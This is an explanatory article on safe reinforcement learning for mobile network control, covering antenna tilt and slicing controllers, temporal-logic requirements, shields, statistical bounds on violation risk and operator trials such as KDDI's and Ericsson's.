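# Safe Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Control: Guarantees and How Long They Hold

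## Learned controllers in mobile networks and the parts of a guarantee

Safe reinforcement learning for mobile network control is a field between radio engineering and computer science. It studies programs that learn by trial and error to adjust a running mobile network, and how to keep them within stated service conditions while they learn and after they change. In reinforcement learning, a program takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over time shifts towards actions that score higher. "Safe" refers to service here, because a badly set antenna leaves a street without signal, and a badly divided radio channel delays traffic that the operator has promised to deliver on time.

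Interest in learned controllers comes from the size of mobile networks. According to KDDI's *Area Optimization Technology in Which Multiple AIs Cooperate* (2026), a press release from the Japanese operator, tuning 100,000 cells by hand would take five engineers about two years and three months (a cell is the area that one antenna of a base station serves). Much of current practice relies on hand-written rules and manual settings. *Safe RAN control* (Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes rules for antenna angles that domain experts usually write, and *Cells on Autopilot* (Illian, Khalili and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators typically set by hand the parameters that phones use to choose a cell, and rarely adapt them. A learned controller could fit its settings to each cell, but it has to try settings whose effects it does not yet know, and an update can change its behaviour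 in situations that engineers had already checked.

### The network and its settings

A radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations, antennas and processing units that connect phones and other devices to the operator's core network. Open RAN is a design in which published interfaces let an operator combine equipment from several suppliers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, a survey by Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), describes how Open RAN divides a base station into three units. The radio unit transmits and receives at the antenna. The distributed unit does the fast processing, including scheduling radio capacity among phones, and the central unit handles slower signalling, such as setting up a connection. Operators judge the network's performance by key performance indicators (KPIs), quantities such as coverage, delay or congestion that software derives from raw counters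 in these units.

Antenna tilt is the vertical angle of an antenna, which an operator can change remotely. Tilting the antenna further down concentrates the signal in a smaller area, raises capacity there and reduces interference in neighbouring cells. Nikou and colleagues point out that too much downtilt leaves some phones below the minimum signal they need.

A network slice is a virtual network with its own service terms that shares antennas and spectrum with other slices. One slice may carry ordinary phone traffic, while another carries traffic from factory machines that need short delays. The controller sets how many resource blocks (small units of the radio channel) each slice receives. When the cell is full, giving more blocks to one slice leaves fewer for the others.

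Handover transfers an active connection from one cell to another. The decision depends on comparing the cells' signal strengths, with an offset that the network adds for each neighbouring cell. A higher offset makes phones move to that cell sooner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to QoSAware Load Balancing in 5G Cellular Networks* (2025) presents a learner that adjusts these offsets within bounds to spread the load and reduce unnecessary handovers.

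Open RAN has two standard places for control programs. The near-real-time controller hosts programs called xApps, which run loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The non-real-time controller hosts rApps, whose loops take longer than 1 second. Lu and colleagues assign handover and resource control to xApps, and long-term resource planning to rApps. Antenna tilt fits the slower loop because it does not need to change every second. Decisions faster than 10 milliseconds would need programs inside the base station, which are not yet a standard tier in the Open RAN specifications.

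The shorter a controller's loop, the more decisions it makes and the more chances it has to go wrong. An xApp that acts every 10 milliseconds makes 8.64 million decisions a day. In a live tilt trial at the Spanish operator MásMóvil, the learner made eight rounds of changes in five weeks, according to *AI*, an undated article by the equipment vendor Ericsson.

### Antenna tilt as a learning problem

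The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. Reinforcement learning adds a reward and a discount factor. Nikou and colleagues, most of them at Ericsson's research division, set up the tilt problem this way for a simulated city with 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users.

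The state of a cell is its current downtilt together with a list of 15 to 45 measurements, mostly KPIs, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. There are three actions: tilt up by a fixed step, hold, or tilt down by the same step, within a range of 1° to 16°. The transition probabilities describe how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action. After each step the learner receives the reward

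$$r = -\log\left(1 + \mathrm{COV}^2 + \mathrm{CAP}^2 + \mathrm{QUAL}^2\right),$$

where the three terms stand for coverage, capacity and quality (the last reflects interference between cells). Because of the minus sign the reward peaks at zero, when all three terms are zero. The formula only makes sense if each term measures a shortfall, as the capacity term does: it indicates congestion.

A policy is the rule by which the controller picks an action from what it observes. The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Nikou and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.9, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of an immediate one. Because later rewards still count, the policy can take a small loss now for a larger gain later.

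The learner starts without knowing the transition probabilities. To find out what tilting an antenna down does in a crowded cell, it has to try it there or use data from somebody who did. Exploration means taking actions to get this information, including actions that look worse than the best one known so far. Retraining means adjusting the policy with new data, often long after it first went into service. When the policy is a neural network, the same weights shape its response in every state, so retraining on data from last week's football crowds can also change what the controller does on a quiet Sunday.

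An obvious remedy for bad behaviour is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the network breaks a condition. With a single condition, the penalised reward is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \nu\, c(s,a),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the condition fails and 0 otherwise, and $\nu$ is a weight that an engineer chooses. Suppose that tilting down in some busy cell earns 1 more than holding, and that in 2% of cases it opens a coverage hole. With $\nu = 20$, tilting down is worth $1 - 0.02 \times 20 = 0.6$ more than holding. The best possible policy under this reward tilts down and opens a hole one time in fifty. Nothing has gone wrong in the learning; the reward simply puts a price on violations, and here the price is worth paying.

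A weight above 50 would reverse the preference, but the engineer needs to know the 2% chance of a hole to see that. A larger weight also does not prevent the first violation. On average the learner must tilt down fifty times before it opens a hole. Until then its data contain only gains of 1 and no penalties, so even a penalty of a million would not change what it learns. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, notes that even a finished policy, which has stopped exploring and takes the actions it rates best, is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe ones.

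Some methods therefore remove the condition from the reward. One method trains the controller with a separate limit on the expected cost, but Lu and colleagues note that the common form of this method meets the limit only on average and only after learning has converged. Another method uses a shield, a component computed from a model and a requirement, to block or replace individual actions that it classifies as unsafe.

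### What a guarantee has to state

Any of these methods may come with the word "guarantee", and the word covers very different promises. A usable one has five parts:

1. The requirement: a condition on the network's behaviour, precise enough that a program can tell whether it was met. "Good coverage" does not qualify. A minimum signal level at 95% of measured points in every hour does.
2. The model or data it is relative to. This may be an MDP built from a simulator, or measurements from particular cells in particular weeks.
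3. The probability and the confidence. The probability concerns how often violations occur; the confidence concerns how far a finite amount of data supports that figure.
4. The period covered: training, operation or both, and for how long.
5. The changes that end it, such as new policy weights, a new base station next door, or drift, meaning a change in the network or its traffic that makes the earlier model wrong.

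The probability means little without the period it covers. At one violation per million decisions, an xApp that acts every 10 milliseconds would cause eight or nine violations a day. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that probabilistic guarantees usually refer to a fixed number of steps because even a tiny constant risk becomes a near certainty over unlimited time.

Papers in this field use "safety" for three kinds of result, which the tilt example helps distinguish. The first is a proof relative to a model, which starts from the MDP and derives, for example, that the chance of a coverage failure within the next 20 steps stays below 1%. If the model treats the surroundings as an adversary that may do anything the model permits, the proof can rule out failure entirely. Both conclusions follow with certainty from the model's transitions, but they provide no evidence that real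 phones and buildings behave like the model.

A statistical bound starts from observations. If a fixed policy passes 300 independent test days without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its daily violation probability is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$, which is just under 1%. The calculation needs no model of radio propagation, but it assumes that the test days resemble the days to come and are independent of one another. Consecutive days in the same district are hardly independent.

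A measured reduction is the simplest of the three. For example, violations might fall from 200 to 20 during a trial. This may benefit customers greatly, but it doesn't limit the number of violations next month, and 20 still occurred during the trial.

An operator can learn less from a flawless proof about a crude simulator than from a careful measurement on its own cells, so these kinds of guarantee do not form a ranking. They also stop applying after different changes. When the policy's weights change, a bound from tests of the old policy no longer applies, and neither does a certificate, which is a machine-checked proof about one given policy. A shield can outlast retraining because it checks actions whichever policy proposes them, but it fails when the network drifts and the shield's model no longer matches it.

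### How far reinforcement learning runs in live networks

When operators announce AI in their networks, they often mean something other than reinforcement learning. Deutsche Telekom's *AI agents for mobile network* (2025) describes a live system, built with Google's Gemini 2.5 language model, that looks for upcoming public events, checks whether nearby antennas can handle the crowd's traffic, and reallocates resources or adjusts configurations. Ericsson (2026) reports large trials, on T-Mobile's live US network, of a neural network that predicts radio conditions. Voice&Data's *BT and Ericsson deploy AI scheduler across EE's London network* reports a commercial rollout of the same kind of software after a trial in September 2026. Both accounts describe software that makes predictions used to choose the transmission rate, and neither mentions a controller that learns by trying settings on customers.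 AT&T (2025) announced that an outside supplier's rApp had optimised its live network in July 2025, but the announcement is about who may supply such programs and does not specify how they learn.

Most research on reinforcement learning avoids networks that serve paying customers. Lu and colleagues find that researchers typically train in simulators, emulators or digital twins (software replicas of a particular network), because service terms tightly restrict exploration in a production network. Some have trained directly on small physical testbeds. One campus network described in the survey has seven radio units and a little over 20 phones, so it uses real radio but is much smaller than a city network. Other studies use data from operating networks without controlling those networks. Illian and colleagues used real-world data to show that their learner could beat conventional reconfiguration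 rules by up to 167%.

Vendor trials went further. At MásMóvil, Ericsson first trained a tilt controller on a simulator, then let it change 127 of the 267 4G cells in the trial area in Malaga, where it continued to learn. No expert filtered its changes before they took effect. Ericsson reports 12% higher download speeds in busy hours and congestion close to zero. The unchanged cells were an imperfect benchmark because tilting an antenna also affects the cells around it. In a second trial, at Swisscom, the software computed new transmission powers for 100 cells on an emulator, without exploring on the live network, and engineers then applied them. The article asserts that a policy trained on a digital twin can go safely into the live network, but gives no bound to support this.

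The largest deployment an operator has described is KDDI's, which introduced distributed reinforcement learning in about 12,000 cells across Miyagi and Aichi prefectures in February 2026. The system sets, among other things, the direction and strength of the radio signal and how user traffic is handled. A small model at each base station applies settings and records the results. A central learner pools these records, trains a common model and sends it back to the base stations. Each pass through this loop retrains the policy and replaces it in many cells at once.

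WirelessWire's *AIが通信エリアを自律的に最適化。研究所と本社の連携で商用化への「死の谷」を越える* (30 November 2026) is an interview with two KDDI researchers and a member of the operator's network staff. It dates the first trial to the second half of 2025 and describes a national rollout as under way. Pooling experience is meant to speed up learning. The researchers estimate that existing methods would need about three years to learn the task, by which time the network and its use would probably have changed.

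KDDI reports a 25% improvement in slow areas since the controller was introduced, counting an area as slow if more than 10% of communication there falls below 5 megabits per second. This criterion can be checked on live cells, which is more than most papers offer. But the before-and-after comparison includes no untouched areas, so it cannot separate the controller's effect from a change in season or traffic, and the figures come from the company that sells the service. Neither the release nor the interview gives a violation rate, a limit on exploration, or a rule for withdrawing an updated model that performs badly.

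The learner is now trained and tested on the live network. In the interview, the team's leader told WirelessWire that concern for customers' service limits both the data the learner can gather and the time available for tests. KDDI is working on a digital twin so that the learner can try many more conditions in software. This would spare customers much of the exploration, but any assurance from the twin would hold only as far as the twin matches the network.

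## Writing a requirement that can be checked

An operator might ask a tilt controller to "keep coverage good while it learns". To make that requirement checkable, someone has to decide what counts as coverage, how much is enough, over what period, and how often the controller may fail, all of which affect which controllers pass.

### From a sentence to numbers

The engineer first chooses a KPI, such as the share of measured points in a cell where phones receive at least a minimum signal. The engineer then sets a threshold, say at least 95% of those points, and a time window over which to average. A long window can hide short failures. If coverage in four successive quarter-hours is 99%, 99%, 99% and 83%, the hourly average is 95% and the cell passes. With 15-minute windows, the last quarter-hour violates the requirement.

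The engineer also has to decide how to combine many measurements into one number. Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026), in *From Intents to Actions*, describe an Ericsson system that turns an operator's request into a template with a field for each of these choices. Three of their examples look like this:

| Request | KPI | Combined as | Measured per | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum user rate above 7 Mbps | throughput | minimum | user | at least 7 Mbps |
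| Mean block error rate smaller than 10% | block error rate (share of data blocks that arrive damaged) | mean | user | at most 10% |
| 95th-percentile latency less than 10 ms | latency | 95th percentile | user | at most 10 ms |

Even here, "above 7" has become "at least 7". That change is harmless, but confusing a minimum with a mean is harmful. If nine users get 20 Mbps and one gets 1 Mbps, the mean is 18.1 Mbps but the minimum is 1 Mbps.

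Once the template exists, a monitor can compute how often the network misses the threshold. Demirel and colleagues give each reading a margin $m_i$, which is negative when the reading fails the condition, and define the violation ratio over the last $W$ readings as

$$\mathrm{VR}(t) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=t-W+1}^{t} \mathbf{1}[m_i < 0].$$

A requirement can cap this ratio, which allows scattered bad readings, or specify that every reading must pass. Neither version can express an order of events, such as "after a bad reading, coverage must recover at once". Engineers use temporal logic for requirements of that kind.

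### Linear temporal logic

Thresholds turn a stream of measurements into statements that are true or false at each reading. Let covHigh stand for "at least 95% of measured points had the minimum signal in this quarter-hour". Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds such statements, called atomic propositions, into formulas about a whole run, meaning an endless sequence of readings. It has the usual signs for "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "if, then" ($\rightarrow$), and adds four operators for time:

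- $\Box p$ (always): $p$ holds now and at every later reading.
- $\Diamond p$ (eventually): $p$ holds now or at some later reading.
- $\bigcirc p$ (next): $p$ holds at the next reading.
- $p\ \mathcal{U}\ q$ (until): $q$ holds now or at some later reading, and $p$ holds at every reading before that.

Next and until are enough to define the others, since $\Diamond p$ is the same as $\text{true}\ \mathcal{U}\ p$ and $\Box p$ is the same as $\neg\Diamond\neg p$.

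The rule that coverage must recover at once after a bad reading becomes

$$\Box(\neg\text{covHigh} \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\text{covHigh}).$$

LTL measures time in readings rather than minutes. This formula allows 15 minutes of poor coverage if readings come every 15 minutes, but only 10 milliseconds if they come every 10 milliseconds. The formula's meaning therefore depends on the time between readings, which the formula doesn't specify.

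### How a formula becomes an automaton

A program checks a run against a formula using an automaton, a small machine that reads the run one step at a time and changes state according to what it reads. The recovery rule needs three states. The automaton starts in "fine" and stays there while coverage is high. A low reading moves it to "warned". From "warned", a high reading moves it back to "fine", and another low reading moves it to "broken", where it stays. If the readings are high, low, high, low, low, the automaton passes through fine, warned, fine, warned and broken, so the fifth reading violates the rule.

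LTL describes endless runs, so checking a formula requires a rule for success that doesn't depend on a last reading. The standard machine for this is the Büchi automaton, which has a finite set of states, one or more starting states, a transition rule for each combination of true propositions, and a set of accepting states. The automaton accepts a run if it can read the run while visiting accepting states infinitely often. In the example, "fine" and "warned" are accepting states and "broken" is not. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula.

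The automaton's state records everything about the past that is needed to check the requirement. A controller need not store last night's readings, because the state "warned" already means that one more low reading breaks the rule. Nikou and colleagues label each state of their MDP with the propositions that hold in it, and combine the MDP with the automaton for the negated formula. Any run that the combination accepts violates the requirement, and a graph search can find it.

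### Safety and liveness

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) gives the usual short definitions, in which a safety property requires that something bad never happens and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. A more precise test is whether a finite run can violate the property. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite reading, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. The recovery rule is a safety property because two low readings in a row violate it. No finite run can violate a liveness property. Even after a thousand low readings, $\Diamond\,\text{covHigh}$ may still come true at the next one.

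The difference between safety and liveness properties matters for a shield that blocks single actions. When a safety property is about to be violated, the shield can block the last action before the violation, or an earlier one if every option at that point would lead to a violation. With a liveness property there may be no such action, because a learner can keep postponing good coverage without any single decision violating the property. A shield can still block an action that would make the good event permanently impossible, but it cannot penalise delay by blocking single actions.

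The usual repair is a deadline. "Coverage recovers within an hour", with readings every 15 minutes, is

$$\Box\big(\neg\text{covHigh} \rightarrow (\bigcirc\text{covHigh} \vee \bigcirc\bigcirc\text{covHigh} \vee \bigcirc\bigcirc\bigcirc\text{covHigh} \vee \bigcirc\bigcirc\bigcirc\bigcirc\text{covHigh})\big),$$

and this is a safety property, since five low readings in a row break it. Most operators who write "eventually" probably have some such deadline in mind.

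### When the formula and its gloss disagree

Nikou and colleagues list three LTL requirements for antenna tilt, each with an English description, but none of the formulas matches its description.

Their first formula concerns quality, coverage and SINR, the ratio of the wanted signal to interference and noise:

$$\varphi_1 = \Box(\neg\text{sinrLow} \wedge \text{qualHigh} \wedge \text{covHigh}).$$

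It demands that all three be good at every reading. According to the gloss, the three are never degraded together, which allows one or two to be poor as long as the third is fine. If "degraded" means low SINR, or quality or coverage that is not high, the formula for the gloss is

$$\Box\neg(\text{sinrLow} \wedge \neg\text{qualHigh} \wedge \neg\text{covHigh}).$$

Three propositions have eight combinations of true and false. $\varphi_1$ permits one of them, and the formula for the gloss permits seven. (A reader who takes "together" to mean any two at once would permit four.)

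The second formula adds overshooting, where an antenna's signal reaches far beyond its own cell:

$$\varphi_2 = (\Diamond\,\text{covHigh}) \wedge (\Diamond\,\text{qualHigh}) \wedge (\Diamond\neg\text{osHigh}).$$

The gloss promises that the antenna never overshoots and will eventually achieve high coverage and high quality. But $\Diamond\neg\text{osHigh}$ asks only that overshooting stop at some point, if just for a single reading. An antenna that overshoots at every reading but one satisfies it. To match the gloss, the last part needs the other operator:

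$$(\Diamond\,\text{covHigh}) \wedge (\Diamond\,\text{qualHigh}) \wedge (\Box\neg\text{osHigh}).$$

If coverage and quality have to be high at the same moment, the first two parts should also be combined into $\Diamond(\text{covHigh} \wedge \text{qualHigh})$. The change from $\Diamond$ to $\Box$ also affects enforcement. As published, $\varphi_2$ is a pure liveness property, but its description in words includes a ban that a shield could enforce action by action.

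The brackets are misplaced in the third formula, $\Box(\Diamond\,\text{covHigh}) \wedge (\Diamond\,\text{qualHigh})$. It requires coverage to be high again and again, but quality to be high at least once. Read literally, the gloss "high coverage and high quality over all futures" means $\Box(\text{covHigh} \wedge \text{qualHigh})$. A weaker reading, that each is high again and again, would be $\Box\Diamond\,\text{covHigh} \wedge \Box\Diamond\,\text{qualHigh}$.

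A program can detect such mismatches once someone has written both versions as formulas. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) does this with an automata library called Spot. Formulas $A$ and $B$ mean the same if no run satisfies $A \wedge \neg B$ and none satisfies $\neg A \wedge B$. By this test, $\varphi_1$ is strictly stronger than its English gloss, so a shield built from it would block actions that the gloss permits. $\varphi_2$ is strictly weaker than its gloss, so a shield built from it would allow overshooting that the gloss forbids. To interpret the paper's counts of unsafe states, which fell when its shield was on, readers need to know which definition the counts use.

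### Probability per decision and per run

A run either satisfies a formula or does not, and radio conditions vary too much for an operator to demand success in every run. The remaining choice is the tolerated probability, and it needs a unit. Suppose a tilt controller decides every 15 minutes for 30 days, which makes 2,880 decisions, and each carries an independent 0.001 chance of a violation. The chance of at least one violation in the run is

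$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{2880} \approx 0.944.$$

A controller that is 99.9% safe per decision therefore has a 94% chance of failing at least once in a month. To keep that monthly risk at 1%, the risk per decision must be about 0.0000035, nearly 290 times lower than the original 0.001.

This result depends on violations being independent. Suppose instead that they come in blocks of ten, for example because a stadium crowd causes them for two and a half hours. Each decision still has a 0.001 chance of a violation, and the expected number is still 2.88. But there are now only 288 independent blocks, so the chance of at least one violation drops to 25%. A limit on average cost would treat the two cases alike. An engineer who doesn't know how violations cluster can add up the chances per decision to get an upper bound on the chance of at least one violation. This bound is about 1% at 0.0000035 per decision,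 but at 0.001 it is 2.88, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

The risk of a violation grows with the number of cells a requirement covers, just as it grows with time. If each of 21 cells has an independent 1% chance of a violation in a month, the chance that at least one has a violation is 19%.

Nikou and colleagues set their tolerance per action. Their shield blocks an action if its probability of leading to a violating run reaches 10%. If every permitted action carried an independent risk of just under 10%, a violation would be more likely than not by the seventh decision. Real actions may be less risky, but the threshold alone does not guarantee that.

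With all the choices made, the operator's requirement could read: "With probability at least 0.99, a run of 2,880 quarter-hour readings in this cell never contains two consecutive readings that each show fewer than 95% of measured points receiving at least the minimum signal." Unlike with "keep coverage good", a program can check whether any given run contains such a pair.

### Requirements that cannot hold together

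Suppose two slices share 100 resource blocks, and the operator requires that each always receive as many as it requests. A run satisfies this requirement if the requests never total more than 100. But phones decide what to request, and when both slices ask for 60 blocks, no division works. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes satisfiable requirements from realizable ones. A requirement is satisfiable if some run satisfies it, and realizable if the controller can keep to it whatever the surroundings do, so the slice requirement is satisfiable but not realizable. The paper concerns robots, but the problem it describes is general, because many shields can reach a state in which no action meets all the safety criteria at once. Kim, Corsi and colleagues therefore test for realizability before deployment, and if the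 test fails, the system has to change.

One way to make a requirement realizable is to add an assumption, as in "If requests never exceed 100 blocks in total, each slice always receives what it requests." Kim and colleagues write requirements as implications of this form, with assumptions about the surroundings on the left of the arrow and the controller's duties on the right. However, the guarantee lapses in the first rush hour that breaks the assumption, which may be when customers need it most.

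The other way is to relax the requirement itself, by lowering a threshold, lengthening a window, raising the tolerated probability or dropping the less important of two demands. Ericsson's tilt work did this manually. *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (Nikou and Orlić, 2021) includes an algorithm step that modifies or relaxes the formula if the model contains no safe run, and Nikou and colleagues report doing this by trial and error.

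Demirel and colleagues automate this step. In their simulation, an operator wants high throughput for the whole cell and a minimum average rate of 7 Mbps for streaming users "whenever possible". Users with a poor signal cannot reach 7 Mbps, and trying to serve them anyway takes radio capacity that others could use better. In one logged case, 60% of the readings in the window violated the threshold. A language model then proposed whether to raise, lower or leave the threshold, and a fixed rule computed the size of the change. The rule had a maximum step size, a maximum number of changes per alert, a waiting time between changes, and a floor and ceiling. The threshold moved from 7.00 to 6.92 Mbps, and the system logged the old value, the new value and the reason. Across the experiment, cell throughput rose by 4.79% once such changes began.

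The other users do gain from this, but the new target of 6.92 Mbps was the average of the readings in the window that triggered the change, and the lowest of those readings was 3.08 Mbps. If software may lower a threshold, the operator can promise customers only the lowest value the software is allowed to set, and the violation ratio may fall because the requirement became easier, not because service improved.

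### Translating requests with language models

Few network engineers write temporal logic, so several groups have used language models to translate requirements into it. Some related work translates requests into other forms. *Towards End-to-End Network Intent Management with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes matching a request, such as one for a low-latency slice in the Paris region, to products in an operator's catalogue and then to orders for network resources. Such an order specifies what to deploy, but a shield would still need a condition to check at each reading.

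Ericsson's templates come closer. Demirel and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on translating requests into the templates' format. Before extra training, every output had the correct format, but only 11.3% had the correct content. After training on their own collection of 90,000 pairs of requests and templates, 98% were correct. The wording in that collection was generated to imitate operators' styles, so engineers' own phrasing could well produce more errors.

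The measurements for LTL come from software and robotics rather than from operators' requests. Newcomb and Ochoa gave 15 requirements from real software documents to six general-purpose models, five times each. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The models did worst on a short requirement that permits manual override except under two named conditions, which only 17% of attempts got right. Typically, a model wrote that if neither condition holds, override is permitted. When one of the conditions does hold, the "if" part is false, so the whole formula is true whether or not override occurs. The same mistake would turn "no tilt changes in busy hours" into "tilt changes are allowed outside busy hours", and a shield built from that would not block any tilt changes.

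Newer models do better, though not on everything. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the strongest models, running each once on three test sets. On instructions for a mobile robot, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the reference formula in 91.0% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 88.5%. The rates were 97.2% and 96.2% on commands for a mine vehicle, but only 74.0% and 73.3% on sentences that call for nested temporal operators.

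Automatic sanity checks catch only a minority of such errors. Quansah and Bonnah's system, built on an older and much smaller model, produced the intended meaning in 27.8% of cases on a large collection from 13 technical domains. It rejected formulas that no run can satisfy and formulas that every run satisfies, but 71.6% of its errors passed both checks. In a sample of 100 of these, 41% had an operator or bracket with the wrong scope, as in Ericsson's third tilt formula, and 28% confused "until" with a related operator. All three of Ericsson's formulas would also pass both checks.

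A translator can also get the logic right but attach it to the wrong measurement. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) found that existing translators handle logical structure reliably but struggle to tie the propositions to the states of a particular system. In a network, $\Box\,\text{covHigh}$ could have the right logical form while covHigh uses the wrong counter or last year's threshold. The paper's benchmark includes sample runs for testing formulas, and an operator could use the same method without reading any logic. One sample would be enough for $\varphi_2$, because an engineer who saw the formula accept a run that overshoots at every reading but one would know that the formula is wrong.

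## Building the model behind the guarantee

A formula is enough to check a finished run, but a shield needs a model of the network to predict what an action will do and block it before it causes a violation. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe a shield's decisions as safe "within the assumed model". Engineers can't derive such a model for a city's radio network from theory alone, so they estimate it from records of earlier actions and what followed them.

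### From records to a model

Each record holds the state before an action, the action, the reward and the next state. Nikou and colleagues collect these records while their tilt controller trains in a simulator. They select some features of the state, divide the range of each into bins, and treat every combination of bins as one state of the MDP. The usual estimate of a transition probability is the share of records in which that transition occurred:

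$$\hat P(s,a,s') = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)},$$

where $N(s,a)$ counts how often the controller took action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ counts how often state $s'$ followed. If the controller tilted down 400 times in some state and coverage was low at the next reading in 20 of those cases, the estimate is 5%.

The last step is to label the states with propositions such as covHigh, which only works if the threshold in the requirement falls on a bin edge. With five equal bins for the share of points with enough signal, the top bin runs from 80% to 100%. Readings of 83% and 97% fall into the same state, and a threshold of 95% gives that state no definite label, so the engineer has to place a bin edge at 95%.

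With $b$ bins per feature and $k$ features, there are $b^k$ states. (Nikou and colleagues print the formula with the number of bins as the exponent, apparently by mistake.) Five bins give 125 states for 3 features and about 30 billion for 15 features, the fewest in Ericsson's tilt controller, which uses 15 to 45 measurements. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can compute shields for billions of states, but the available data cover far fewer. A cell that reports every 15 minutes produces 35,040 records a year, so nearly all of the 30 billion states would have none. Using two bins instead of five reduces the count for 15 features to 32,768 states, but it also merges situations that may behave differently. Gaussian-process models avoid bins by assuming that similar settings give similar results.

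### Companion models and hidden history

To limit this growth, Ericsson uses a companion MDP, which Nikou and Orlić describe as a small model that keeps only the features named in the requirement. The system holds several companions with different features and picks the one that matches the formula. The first of the three tilt formulas includes SINR, quality and coverage, so with five bins per feature its companion has 125 states.

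Leaving out features is harmless if they don't affect safety. But a requirement covers the quantities an operator cares about, and other quantities may affect those. Taken literally, the rule drops the antenna's current tilt because it appears in none of the three formulas, even though tilting the antenna down one more degree has a very different effect at 3° than at 15°.

A small example shows the damage. Suppose the model keeps only whether coverage is high or low, and consider the action "hold the present tilt". At a shallow tilt the next reading is low 1% of the time, and at a steep tilt 41% of the time, whatever the present reading. A tenth of the records come from steep tilts, in long unbroken stretches. The chances of a low reading next are then as follows:

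| What is known | Chance that the next reading is low |
|---|---|
| Coverage is high now | 3.5% |
| Coverage is high now and was high before | 2.5% |
| Coverage is high now and was low before | 30% |
| The tilt is steep | 41% |

An MDP assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Here it also depends on the previous reading, because an earlier low reading is evidence of a steep tilt. The model has a single state for high coverage and assigns it the average risk, 3.5%. A shield that blocks actions with a risk of 10% or more, as Ericsson's does, would therefore let the controller hold a steep tilt whenever coverage happened to be high.

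More records from the same controller would make the 3.5% estimate more precise, but it would still depend on the policy that produced them. If retraining leads the controller to spend half its time at steep tilts, the chance of a low reading after a high one rises to 16%, although neither the network nor the requirement has changed. A shield's guarantee therefore still holds after retraining only if its model keeps every feature that affects later violations.

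In this example, putting the tilt back into the model fixes the problem but multiplies the number of states by the number of tilt bins. Finding out which features are missing is harder. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also allows a reduced model if it contains all the safety-relevant information, and assumes that the engineer knows that model's probabilities. Nikou and colleagues leave the loss of accuracy from using companion MDPs to future work.

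### How many samples one probability needs

Even with the right features, 20 low readings in 400 do not prove that the true chance is 5%. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed share can stray. For $n$ independent samples, the chance that the share differs from the true probability by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a tolerated error probability $\delta$ gives

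$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and 99% confidence ($\delta = 0.01$), the formula requires 6,623 samples. Collecting one every 15 minutes takes 69 days, provided the controller takes the same action in the same state every time. Such a result is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) because, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) derives the one-sided version, for cases where only a lower bound is needed. This version requires 5,757 samples at the same settings.

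The formula requires independent samples, and readings from the same cell 15 minutes apart are unlikely to be independent. If only one reading in ten brought new information, the 69 days would become almost two years. Collecting samples online through a reduced model can also make them dependent, as a counterexample in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) shows, and the standard bounds then do not apply. The paper instead uses inequalities for weakly dependent samples to prove guarantees for models that merge only states with similar behaviour.

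Hoeffding's inequality also gives an unnecessarily wide margin for rare events, because the margin is the same whether the observed share is 50% or zero. The Clopper-Pearson interval depends on the observed count and contains the probabilities under which a count at least that extreme would not be too unlikely. If none of 1,000 records shows a violation, Hoeffding's upper bound at 99% confidence is 5.1%, while Clopper-Pearson's is 0.5%. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compared such methods and found that Clopper-Pearson gives narrower intervals near 0 and 1, where a well-run network's violation probabilities should lie.

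Very small probabilities still take a lot of data to verify under any method. Keeping the monthly risk at 1% required a risk of about 0.0000035 per decision. To support that figure with 99% confidence, an operator would need about 1.3 million independent decisions without a violation. At one decision every 15 minutes, that would take more than 37 years in one cell.

A model can shorten this if a violation takes two steps. Suppose a low reading follows a high one with probability 0.00187, and a second low reading follows the first with the same probability. The probability of both is 0.0000035, but each step needs only about 2,500 samples free of the event. This saves nothing with live records, because the second step can only be observed after a low reading, and collecting 2,500 low readings again takes about 1.3 million decisions. A simulator that can start in the low state needs about 5,000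 samples altogether. Meggendorfer and colleagues distinguish three ways to sample: drawing from any state and action at will, running simulations that always restart at the beginning, and using a fixed batch of past records.

### Many probabilities at once

A model with 125 states, three actions and five possible next states for each state-action pair contains 1,875 transition probabilities. If each probability has its own 99% confidence interval, up to about 19 intervals would miss the true value on average, and a shield that relied on one of those intervals could allow a dangerous action.

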